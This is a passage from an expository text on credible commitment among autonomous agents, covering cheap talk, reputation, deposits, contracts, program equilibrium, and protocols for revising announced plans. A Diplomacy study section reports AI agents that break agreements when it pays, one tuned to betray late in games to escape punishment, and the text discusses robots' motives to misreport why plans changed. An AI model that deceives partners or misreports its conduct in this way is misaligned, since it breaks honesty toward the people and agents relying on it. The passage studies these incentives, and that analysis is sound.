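The robot earns 1 more by being careless, whatever the other does, so "I will be careful" is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because the robot wants the other to be careful whatever it plans to do itself. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran a game of this type with students in Barcelona. The sender announced cooperation in 71 of 90 rounds but then cooperated in only 7 of those 71. Agranov finds that messages limited to intended actions generally have little effect in such games, while free conversation,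 especially face to face, has much more.

### Aumann's stag hunt

The two tests come apart in an example that Robert Aumann published in 1990. Two hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits alone. In a warehouse, the stag could be a heavy crate that takes two robots to lift, and the rabbits small parcels:

| | Partner goes to the crate | Partner takes parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to the crate | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
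| Robot takes parcels | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I will go to the crate" is self-committing because, if a robot's partner believes the announcement, the robot earns 9 by going and 8 by taking parcels instead. But a robot that plans to take parcels also wants its partner at the crate, because it then earns 8 instead of 7, so it would make the same announcement. Aumann concluded that the announcement conveys no information and should not affect what anyone does.

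Replying to an earlier version of the argument in 1988, Joseph Farrell said that whether the announcement can be believed depends on when the speaker decides. If the robot has already chosen parcels, it has reason to lie. If it speaks first and chooses afterwards, it can reason that its partner will probably believe it, which makes the crate its own best choice. *Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020) formalizes this by assuming that receivers believe a speaker whenever every message the speaker could have sent would be believable. Both "crate" and "parcels" meet this condition if the robot speaks before choosing, and the players end up at the crate. If the robot has already chosen, the messages don't meet the condition and talking has no effect.

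Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, objects that Aumann's conclusion assumes far more than that players are rational. The players' whole difficulty is that neither knows what the other will do, and few people would assume that a message has no influence at all. A speaker who expects some receivers to take messages at face value should announce the crate and go to it.

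Two sets of experiments tested Aumann's argument directly. In Charness's, senders marked their intention on a slip of paper. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), both players in a pair announced their intentions at the same time, by typing them into computers. The paper also reports a version in which a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the other did, so Aumann's argument did not apply.

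| Experiment | Who announced, and when | Pairs reaching the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charness | Nobody | 16% |
| Charness | One player, before choosing | 86% |
| Charness | One player, after choosing | 38% |
| Clark and colleagues | Nobody | 5.5% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players, before choosing | 18.5% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's argument not applicable | Both players, before choosing | 70% |

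In Clark and colleagues' Manchester experiment, pairs who had both announced the better option reached it 32 times out of 130. In a version of the game to which Aumann's argument doesn't apply, they reached it 137 times out of 148. This difference appears to support Aumann strongly, but the payoffs alone can't explain the low Manchester rate, because 84% of pairs reached the best outcome when Charness reran the same payoffs with one-way paper messages. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that paper may be more credible than a screen, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. Honesty alone doesn't explain the Barcelona results either, because the same kind of students lied freely in the prisoner's dilemma.

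So Aumann's claim that messages do nothing is too strong, but a message is not always enough to move players to the better outcome. Agranov adds that messages help much less when only one player gains from the move.

Farrell's point about timing is a problem for robots, because a robot usually computes a plan before broadcasting it. This looks like Charness's weaker case, where senders chose before sending their messages, but those senders could not change their choice, whereas a robot can usually replan. A partner has more reason to suspect a robot that has locked in its plan than one that would switch to the crate on learning that the partner had believed its message.

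With these payoffs, a robot should go to the crate only if it is more than 87.5% sure that its partner will. If a robot honestly declares 80% because its motor sometimes fails, its partner will stay away, leaving it alone at the crate. The robot therefore has a motive to say 90%, even though both robots want the same outcome.

### Why partly opposed interests make messages coarse

A speaker may also know a fact that the listener doesn't. Suppose the robot needs *t* seconds to clear the junction, depending on its load. The robot knows *t*, but the van knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The van wants to wait exactly *t* seconds, while the robot wants it to wait *t* + 2 to leave a margin. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between the actual wait and the wait it wants.

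The robot cannot credibly state an exact number. If the van took "9 seconds" literally, a robot that needed 7 would say 9. If the van subtracted 2 to correct for this, the robot would add 4, and so on. But the robot can send one of two coarse messages:

- "Short" means that it needs between 0 and 6 seconds, and the van waits 3.
- "Long" means that it needs between 6 and 20 seconds, and the van waits 13.

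A robot that needs 5 seconds would like the van to wait 7. It says "short", because 3 is closer to 7 than 13 is. A robot that needs exactly 6 seconds wants a wait of 8, which is equally far from 3 and 13, so the boundary between the two messages must be at 6 seconds. The robot that needs 5 seconds would still like to exaggerate a little, but the only other message would make the van wait too long.

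Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, a speaker in equilibrium divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more intervals there can be. If the robot wanted only half a second to spare, it could use four messages, with boundaries at 2, 6 and 12 seconds. If it wanted 5 seconds or more, it could not convey any information.

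Coarse messages help both agents. Without any message, the van would wait 10 seconds and its average squared error would be about 33. With two possible messages, the error falls to about 12. The robot benefits equally because its average loss is always the van's plus 4.

The robot's load is already fixed when the robot reports it, so the report cannot change it. But the robot may still be undecided about its plan, and announcing one can give it a reason to act as announced. The self-committing test therefore applies to announced plans and has no counterpart for reports of fact.

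The coarseness result also depends on the robot knowing something that the van doesn't. In the first junction table, both players know all the payoffs. Their interests are partly opposed, since each wants to go first, but "I will cross" is still exact and believable, so conflict over a plan doesn't always make the message vague. When the plan depends on a hidden fact, such as the robot's load or deadline, the robot may again have to be vague. Once the robot has locked in its plan, the plan is also a hidden fact, and the relevant motives are the robot's motives for misreporting it.

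### Wide claims and narrow lies

A robot can also declare a wide envelope because the width is useful to it. Suppose it expects to enter the junction between seconds 40 and 50 but declares "between 30 and 70 seconds, 99%". The declaration may be honest, but it also keeps the van away for 40 seconds and leaves the robot free to stop for another parcel.

In Schlag and Vida's model, a speaker can name a set of actions instead of a single one, which makes the message a kind of envelope. This vagueness can be harmless. If the robot could credibly have said "crate", its partner can work out that it intends to go to the crate even when it says nothing definite. But the partner has to know the robot's payoffs to do this. A van that doesn't know them has to plan for every action the announcement allows.

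A charge for width can correct the robot's incentive to declare too wide a window. Suppose an extra second of width is worth 3 to the robot when its window is a single instant, and this value falls steadily to zero at 30 seconds. The waiting vans lose 2 for each second of width. If width is free, the robot declares a 30-second window and gains 45, while the vans lose 60. If the robot pays 2 per second, it declares a 10-second window and gains 25 before the charge, while the vans lose 20.

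The same charge does not deter a lie that uses a narrow window. Suppose the robot sells snacks outside a station, and a rival firm's robot undercuts it whenever both are there. The robot announces that it will arrive within a 2-second window at half past twelve but comes at noon, so the rival arrives half an hour after it. If the lie is worth 20, the robot gains 16 after paying 4 for the window's width. Because the charge is based on width, the robot pays less for this lie than the 20 it would have paid for an honest 10-second window.

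Stopping the lie requires a charge for misses, such as the one in the interval score. At 90% coverage and these prices, the charge is 20 × 2 = 40 for each second outside the window, so missing by one second would cancel the gain. Someone still has to collect the money, which requires a deposit or a contract.

Without such a charge, the rival should doubt the announcement. If the rival believed it and came at half past twelve, the robot would want to be elsewhere, so the announcement is not self-committing. The lie works only if the rival has some other reason to believe the robot, such as the robot's good record.

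### Reputation

A good record can also keep the robot honest, because a lie puts it at risk. Suppose a lie gains the robot *g* now and costs it *v* in every later round, because receivers no longer believe it. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the robot gives to the next round relative to the present one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Honesty pays if

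$$g \le v(\delta+\delta^2+\delta^3+\dots)=\frac{v\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \frac{g}{g+v}.$$

If the robot gains 20 by lying about the station and losing trust lowers its payoff by 5 per round, it stays honest as long as δ is at least 0.8. A robot with δ = 0.9 would stay honest unless lying gained it more than 45. A record of honest declarations made when little was at stake is therefore weak evidence about what the robot will do when it could gain 100 by lying.

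A reputation for honesty can be worth more than a reputation for always doing the same thing. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives the example of a firm whose customers buy from it when they trust it. Supplying high quality then earns the firm 1 when its costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high. If costs are low 70% of the time, a firm known for always supplying high quality averages 0.4. A firm known for honesty averages 0.7, because it can announce low quality when costs are high and earn nothing in those periods instead of losing 1. Likewise, an honest robot can announce "I will cross" or "I will wait" as the situation requires.

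A firm may never build such a reputation, though. If customers suspect that only a dishonest firm would promise high quality, honest firms avoid promising it, and customers never see evidence against their suspicion. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm avoids this problem if customers think each action might occasionally be the only one available to it. Honest firms then sometimes have to promise high quality, so the promise can't be a sure sign of dishonesty. Robots probably meet this condition, since a blocked path or a low battery can leave them only one option.

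The formula for δ assumes that receivers recognise every lie and never mistake an honest miss for one. But an honest robot that declares 90% misses one window in ten. Suppose receivers stop trusting a robot for good after a single miss. If an honest robot misses with probability ε and a lying one with probability *d*, the condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{g}{(1-\varepsilon)g+(d-\varepsilon)v}.$$

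With ε = 0.1 and a lie that is always detected (*d* = 1), the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.89. If the lie is an exaggeration that proves false only four times in ten, the threshold is above 1, so no robot would stay honest, however patient. An honest robot expects to lose its reputation soon anyway, and lying doesn't bring that loss forward enough to deter it.

Receivers can make fewer such mistakes by judging a longer record, but a liar then benefits for longer before they react. They can also record more about each interaction. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that records can support more kinds of behaviour when they depend on what both parties did. If a log showed that a van had blocked the robot's path, an honest robot would not lose trust over that miss. Crawford suggests that conversation can also help, because one side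 can ask what the other was thinking before concluding that it broke an agreement.

Easily obtained new identities also undermine reputation. If a robot can lie and then re-register under a new name that receivers trust at once, *v* is zero and the threshold is 1. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem on the internet. One solution is to treat newcomers poorly at first. With *g* = 20, *v* = 5 and δ = 0.9, six rounds of distrust would make lying and re-registering unprofitable, but honest newcomers would suffer the same six rounds. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better.

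Avoiding that loss requires changing the rules about identity. With an entry fee of just over 22, receivers could trust newcomers immediately, but the fee would shut out robots with little to gain from taking part. Friedman and Resnick also propose an identifier that each participant can obtain only once and that need not reveal who the participant is.

A known last round is a harder problem. A robot that its operator will scrap on Friday has nothing to lose by lying in its final declaration, so receivers should ignore it. The robot then has no trust to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The argument fails if nobody knows which round will be the last, which is what Friedman and Resnick assume. They also cite work by Steven Tadelis showing that a trader who can sell its name on leaving has a reason to protect it until the end. A fleet operator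 could get a similar effect by keeping one record for the whole fleet, so that a lie on one robot's last day reduces the other robots' credibility.

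## Making a declaration binding

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that an agent can gain by giving up some of its own options. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. At the junction, a robot that visibly cannot stop would get its 3 points for crossing, because the van would rather wait and get 1 than collide and lose 10.

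*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) summarises Schelling's two conditions for gaining from a commitment: it must be irreversible, and the rival must reliably learn of it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel in thick fog gains nothing, because the other driver can't see it.

Talk alone can settle who goes first at the junction, as long as only one agent speaks. Binding matters more when an announcement is not self-committing, meaning that the robot would rather do something else once the other agent believes the announcement.

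### Ruling actions out

An enforced envelope commits an agent to a subset of its possible actions. If a robot makes an enforceable declaration that it will enter the junction between seconds 40 and 50, it gives up every other entry time but can still choose any moment inside that window.

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) and *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009) study games in which players first rule out some of their own actions and then play with those that remain. An earlier working paper (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) gives the examples of a general who burns a bridge behind his troops and a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage.

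Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, has a small example that fits the robot and the van. The payoffs are Ishii's, with labels added, and the robot's come first:

| | Van relies on the window | Van ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps to the window | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Robot enters when it likes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a commitment, the robot does better by entering when it likes, whatever the van does. The van can work this out, so it ignores the window and each gets 1. If the robot first makes itself unable to enter outside the window, the van gets 2 by relying on the window and 0 by ignoring it, so it relies on the window and each gets 2. Only the robot needs to bind itself. If the van bound itself to rely on the window and the robot stayed free, the robot would enter when it liked and get 3.

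Making a declaration binding also changes the robot's arrival time. Bade and colleagues prove that if a commitment leads to an outcome that was not an equilibrium before, at least one player ends up at the edge of its permitted range. Their proof covers actions along a scale, where each player has a single best point and does worse the further it is from that point. A robot whose best entry time is second 58, but which has to enter by second 50, does best to enter at second 50. Vans should therefore expect arrivals to bunch at the edge of an enforced window, and a robot with imperfect motors has to aim a little earlier to avoid entering late.

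A wide envelope can still benefit the agent that declares it. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study a leader who can commit only to one of several adjoining intervals. The leader's payoff then lies between its payoffs from making no commitment and from committing to an exact action.

### Deposits

Few robots can make a late entry physically impossible, but a robot can make it expensive by leaving a deposit with a third party and losing it if caught. Suppose the robot gains *g* by deviating and a roadside camera catches a deviation with probability *d*. A deposit *D* deters the robot if *dD* ≥ *g*. With a gain of 100 and 80% detection, the deposit has to be at least 125.

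The third party has to verify when the robot entered, using equipment that the robot's operator doesn't control. But a late entry does not prove a breach, because an honest robot that claims 95% misses one window in twenty. If it forfeits the deposit for every miss that the camera catches, it has a 4% chance of losing the money even when it does its best. Deviating raises that chance to 80%. Only the difference of 76 percentage points deters it, so the deposit has to be about 132. In general,

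$$D \ge \frac{g}{d(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where ε is the honest miss rate and a robot that deviates always misses. The honest robot then loses about 5.3 per declaration on average, which might lead it to declare wider windows or stop declaring at all.

The third party could instead count misses over 100 declarations and keep the deposit only if there are ten or more. An honest robot has about a 2.8% chance of that. If the camera catches every miss, one deliberate miss raises the chance to about 6%, so the deposit has to be about 3,150 to deter it. The honest robot's average loss falls to about 0.9 per declaration, but its operator has to tie up far more money. A robot with two misses after 95 crossings can also break its last five declarations without losing the deposit.

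A better test uses a log that the robot cannot alter to check whether its planner was still aiming for the window when it missed. A robot stuck behind a pushchair has missed honestly, while one that stopped for another parcel has broken its word. The deposit then guarantees the attempt, and a scoring rule can check the 95% separately. (A deposit can also work as a price for withdrawing, which comes up with changes of plan.)

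### Contracts

Under a contract, the agent that breaks its word pays the agent that relied on it. The two delivery firms with a shared map had no reason to believe each other's promises to survey carefully. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, start from the same game with 8 points taken off every payoff. In their contract, a player who defects pays the other 1.5 points, and if both defect, the payments cancel. For the two robots, this gives:

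| | Other is careful | Other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is careful | 7, 7 | 6.5, 6.5 |
| Robot is careless | 6.5, 6.5 | 6, 6 |

Each robot now earns half a point more by being careful, whatever the other does. Both firms should sign, because without the contract both would be careless and get 6.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can make every equilibrium of a game maximise the players' total payoff. The proof assumes that everyone can see the full state of the game, that a single agent proposes the contract, and that payments can depend on every agent's actions. For payments to depend only on the resulting state, deviations must be detectable, meaning that a state that can follow when everyone complies can never follow when one agent deviates, and that deviations by different agents lead to different states.

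An arrival time alone does not show why a robot missed its declared window. An entry at second 53 could be due to a pushchair, a detour or a van that crept forward. A contract about arrivals therefore needs a record of what each agent did, or payments that allow for honest misses. For example, the robot could pay the van 132 for every miss the camera catches, and the van could pay the robot 5.3 for every declaration. A robot that misses 5% of its windows would break even, and one that misses more would lose money.

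Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight simulated agents, which learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. In one of the five games, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars approaching a merge. It loses 100 points for every time step before it gets through, while each car loses 1. The ambulance can offer a contract that gives points to cars that are behind it at the merge and takes points from those still ahead. Total reward was significantly higher with contracts than without them. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation in groups of every size.

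Standard training with contracts worked less well in more complicated games, such as one where agents have to clean a river before apples will grow. The agents did better when they practised under randomly chosen contracts before learning which to propose and accept.

The gains may be shared very unevenly. In the proof, the proposer offers terms that leave the others no better off than they would be without a contract, and so keeps the whole gain. If several agents can propose contracts, the best total outcome is no longer guaranteed.

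### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A shop that advertises "we will match any competitor's price" has made a conditional commitment. Such commitments need careful wording. If two robots each commit to entering the junction one second after the other robot does, no pair of entry times satisfies both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes the same problem with two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50. Its solution is to make each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment, not on the resulting action. Every pair of texts then has to produce a definite action for each side.

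Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce that has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's type. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate, even though they play only once and neither had to hire a lawyer. Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, commitments of this kind can support any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

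Each robot must be able to verify the other's commitment before it acts. If an honest declaration turns out wrong, the other robot does not retaliate, because its commitment depends on the text of the first robot's commitment, not on what happened at the crossing. Someone still has to make sure that each robot does what its own commitment says.

Software can make such commitments directly. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines players who each submit a program that can read the other's. One program cooperates if the other is identical and defects otherwise. If both mapping firms submit it, both survey carefully and get 7. A firm that submits anything else faces a careless partner and gets at most 6, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz also requires every program to halt, so that two programs cannot wait for each other forever.

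This arrangement is brittle because a program with one extra space is no longer identical, even though it behaves the same way. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) therefore studies programs that run each other to see what they do. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. The small probability stops the two programs from simulating each other endlessly. At 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

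To use this at a junction, the van would have to verify the robot's code and that this code controls the robot's motors. A breach would then be clearly different from an honest miss, since a breach means that the robot ran some other program. But the operator would have to reveal how the robot plans, which it might not want to show a competitor.

### Diplomacy agents that break agreements

Agents can also enforce agreements themselves by punishing whoever breaks them. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tests this in a game where seven players compete for territory in Europe. Before each turn, pairs of agents can agree either to a peace pact, which rules out moves against the other player's territory, or to the exact moves each side will make.

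When the agents could not break these agreements, those that negotiated won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't communicate. The researchers then added "deviators", agents that made agreements but broke them whenever that looked advantageous. The best deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

As a defence, the researchers had some agents stop negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement. Other agents also punished that player by choosing moves that lowered its chance of winning and raised their own. When most players punished broken agreements, the players that broke them won less often than the punishers.

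The researchers also tuned a deviator to choose the best moment to break an agreement against six punishers. It kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1% to 1.7% more often than the punishers did. In the peace-pact games where it broke an agreement, it waited until turn 82 on average, and those games lasted an average of 101 turns. By then, the others could do little to punish it. A 99.8% rate of keeping agreements is therefore weak evidence that such an agent can be trusted late in a game.

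Punishing also sets the punisher back, so agents have some incentive to leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is close to stable, but not fully stable.

Every player in Diplomacy can see every move, and units always receive the orders their players intended, so a broken agreement is always deliberate. On the road, if robots were punished the first time they failed to act as declared, an honest robot that claims 95% confidence in each declaration would probably be punished within 14 declarations.

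### Contracts between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation among six language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models played four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

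In the contract version, each model proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if all players accepted it. In the mediator version, they voted on rules for a third party that would play on behalf of anyone who delegated to it. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population that gradually shifted towards the models with the highest scores.

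| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their past actions shown | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, with their past partners' records shown too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the mixed population, partly because one well-designed proposal was often enough for everyone. Selection did not favour defectors once either was in place. But universal defection is still an equilibrium under all these arrangements, so the good results depend on the models reaching the better equilibrium.

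The average also hides differences between models. With contracts, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1, meaning they did better than they would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", scored 0.56. An agent that accepts terms too readily can get little of the gain from a binding agreement.

Acceptance by all sides matters in theory too. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players will not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can bind themselves to make payments without the other's consent.

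In these games, as in those of Christoffersen and colleagues, software carried out every contract perfectly. The results show the value of enforcement, but not how well contracts work when an honest agent sometimes fails to do what it declared.

### When receivers see the commitment imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, argued that even slight noise in how a rival observes a commitment destroys its value. Huck and Müller's version of the game shows why. The leader moves first, and its payoff comes first in each cell (the labels are added):

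| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pushes ahead | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader pushes ahead, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 4.80. Suppose instead that the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. A follower that is certain the leader will push ahead will treat any sign of the leader holding back as an error and give way regardless. But then the leader can hold back and get 6.40, so the follower's certainty was misplaced. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, the leader holds back, the follower stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20.

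In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that this depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one of these, with 1% noise, the leader pushes ahead 99% of the time. The follower always gives way when it sees the leader push ahead, and does so about half the time when it sees the leader hold back. The leader averages about 4.78. Even with 10% noise, the leader averages 4.60 in the corresponding equilibrium, so it keeps most of its advantage.

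Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 students, who played five rounds with a new partner each time. These are the numbers of leaders, out of 20, who pushed ahead:

| Noise | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Noise of 10% made leaders more hesitant at first, as Bagwell's argument suggests, but they went ahead more often as they gained experience. With 1% noise, almost all of them went ahead by the end. These results favour van Damme and Hurkens, at least for people playing a simple game.

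A cost to observe a commitment may be as damaging as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower faces even a small cost to observe the leader's move, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe it. Commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. A robot that wants others to rely on its commitment should still make the proof easy to check, for instance by broadcasting a signed receipt for its deposit along with the declaration.

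### Lost flexibility, threats and races

A binding declaration can force the robot to do something that has become a bad idea. If a child runs into the road at second 48, the robot should stop, whatever it declared. One way to allow this is to bind only the entry times, as in "if I enter, it will be between seconds 40 and 50". Stopping then never breaks the commitment, but the van can no longer be sure that the robot will be out of its way by a certain time.

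With this exception, a van that knows the robot will always brake for it can turn in front of the robot and take the 3 points itself. In effect, the robot has not bound itself to proceed, and no deposit of its own can change that while emergency braking is exempt. It would need a rule that penalises the van for forcing it to brake.

Binding also makes threats credible. In the map game, one robot could commit to surveying carefully 60% of the time if the other is always careful, and never otherwise. The other robot gets an average of 6.2 by complying and at most 6 by refusing, so it complies. The first robot gets 7.4, more than the 7 it would get if both were always careful. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers lopsided outcomes like this one as well as fair ones, so a system that enforces any commitment agents make will enforce this one too.

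Agents have a reason to hurry when the first to bind itself gets more. Suppose the robot and the van can each bind themselves to go first, and must choose simultaneously whether to do so. As in the first junction table, the one that goes first gets 3 and the one that waits gets 1, while each gets 0 if both wait and −10 if neither can stop. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds itself with probability 3/14, or about 21%. Both do so in about 4.6% of meetings, and each averages only 0.21, less than it would get by always letting the other go first. A registry could prevent these collisions by refusing binding declarations that conflict with one it has already accepted, although agents would then race to register.

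Agents that share a best outcome may not need to race to commit. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) let players rule out actions over several rounds, losing a little payoff each time, or give up the right to make further commitments. In a stag hunt, such as the one with the heavy crate, their theory allows only the outcome in which both go to the crate. The players can reach it without ruling anything out, because a player that doubted its partner would have bound itself to go, so not doing so shows confidence in the partner.

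Taking turns can also help when interests conflict. Ishii constructs a larger game in which each player has five actions. If the players can rule out actions only once and don't randomise which ones they rule out, they can get at most 2 points each. With four rounds, they can get 9 and 10, because each player can wait to see the other give up a tempting action before giving up one of its own.

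## When plans or policies change after the announcement

At second 0 the robot declares that it will enter the junction between seconds 40 and 50. By second 20 it has a different plan. Four causes could explain the change, with different consequences:

| Cause | Example | Who is to blame | Earliest warning | Past record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | A pushchair blocks the pavement | Nobody, if the declared 10% allowed for it | Often a few seconds | Still valid, and a miss counts |
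| New information | The city reports roadworks at the junction | The operator, if the robot could have checked first | When the robot learns of it | Still valid while such news arrives at its usual rate |
| Better offer | Another customer pays more for an immediate pickup | The robot's side, which could have kept its word | Before the robot accepts | Still valid, and a miss counts |
| New policy | The operator installs a retrained planner | The operator, who chose the moment | Before installation | No longer a guide to the robot |

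A missed window should count as a miss even if the robot was right to take the better offer. If operators could strike such cases from the record, the record would show only how well the robot keeps to its windows when no better offer comes along. The van usually can't tell whether the robot changed its plan because it got a better offer or because a pushchair was in the way, so the robot also has a motive to blame every change on a pushchair.

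*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gives a rule for when an agent should drop an intention. The agent keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can. If it adopted the goal for a particular reason, it may also drop it once it believes that the reason no longer holds. A robot crossing to deliver a parcel may therefore give up the crossing if the junction is closed or the customer cancels, but a pushchair in its way justifies only a delay. If the robot was crossing because this was the best-paid job available, it may also leave as soon as it learns of a better-paid one. The van would therefore need to know the robot's reason for crossing to judge how firm the plan is.

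### Getting the new version to the receiver

A robot that changes its plan has to replace a message that others are already using. A protocol for this needs several parts:

- A version number, so that receivers can tell which message is newest.
- An expiry time, as described earlier.
- A superseding message, which names the version it replaces.
- An acknowledgement, by which a receiver confirms that it has the new version.
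- A freeze period before the action, during which the robot may not change its plan.

(Drone traffic systems also give each filed plan a state, and road-vehicle standards set rules for resending messages.)

A delayed message can cause a collision if, for example, a parked lorry hides a robot from a van and the robot needs about five seconds to clear the junction.

| Second | Robot | Van |
|---|---|---|
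| 0 | Sends version 1: "enter between 40 and 50" | Receives it and plans to turn at 56 |
| 20 | Gets stuck and sends version 2: "enter between 55 and 65" | Receives nothing, because the radio channel is congested |
| 56 | Approaches the kerb | Turns |
| 57 | Enters the junction | Is in the robot's path |
| 58 | | Receives version 2 |

Two agents can disagree about their commitments even when each follows the newest version it has. Chopra and Singh (2009) point out in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* that such disagreements can arise simply because messages between agents take time, and that earlier work had largely ignored the problem.

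Version numbers prevent the van from treating an old copy of version 1 as the latest plan when it arrives after version 2. They would not have prevented this collision, because the van had no way to detect that version 2 existed.

An expiry time would have helped. Suppose the robot repeats version 1 every five seconds, and each copy is valid for 15 seconds after it is sent. The last copy goes out at second 15, so the van stops relying on it at second 30 and waits until it can see the junction. Each copy has to carry its sending time, and the robot's and van's clocks have to agree. If the van counted the 15 seconds from arrival instead, and the last copy took 30 seconds to arrive, that copy would stay valid until second 60.

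If the agents use acknowledgements, the robot must keep to both versions until the van confirms the new one. The windows 40–50 and 55–65 do not overlap, so the robot has to stay out of the junction until then. The van's confirmation may also get lost, so after sending it, the van should stay out of the junction during both windows until it knows that the robot received it. Further confirmations never remove the doubt completely, because the last one sent can always get lost.

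The freeze period has to cover the time a change takes to have an effect. If the message and the reply can each take a second, and the van needs two seconds to replan and three to brake, the freeze has to last seven seconds, so the robot should stop revising at second 33. If it gets stuck after that, it should stay out of the junction until the van has acknowledged a new window. A longer freeze protects slower receivers, but the robot has to settle its plan with less information.

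### Limiting how far the plan can move

Agents can also cope with late messages by keeping each new plan close to the old one, so that an outdated version is still roughly right. Control engineers do this in distributed model predictive control. Each vehicle plans a path some seconds ahead, follows the first part, then plans again from its new position. The vehicles exchange their planned paths.

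In a scheme by Dunbar and Murray (2006), in *Distributed receding horizon control for multi-vehicle formation stabilization*, all vehicles replan at the same moments, δ seconds apart. Before each update, a vehicle sends its neighbours the unused part of its last plan, with a short extension at the end. Its new plan must then satisfy

$$\lVert z^{\text{new}}(\tau)-z^{\text{announced}}(\tau)\rVert \le \delta^2\kappa$$

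at every moment τ of the planning horizon, where *z* is the vehicle's position and velocity and κ is a constant that the designer chooses. A vehicle can always satisfy this constraint by carrying on as announced.

Small changes can still add up. Suppose the vehicles plan 10 seconds ahead and replan every δ = 0.5 seconds, with κ = 0.8, and measure the deviation in metres, ignoring velocity. Each new plan can differ from the last by up to 0.5² × 0.8 = 0.2 metres. Over the 20 updates in 10 seconds, the vehicle can end up as far as 4 metres from the position in its first plan. For a horizon of *T* seconds, the limit is about *T*δκ. Replanning every quarter of a second would reduce the maximum change per update to 0.05 metres and the total to 2 metres.

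Dunbar and Murray prove that the vehicles settle near their intended formation if they replan often enough. The proof requires more frequent updates when κ is larger, so a designer can't give the vehicles more room to change their plans just by raising κ. If doubling κ means halving δ, the permitted change δ²κ is halved too. The limit that provides this stability also makes the vehicles less agile, because a vehicle whose first plan was sluggish has to stay close to that plan and will move sluggishly later too.

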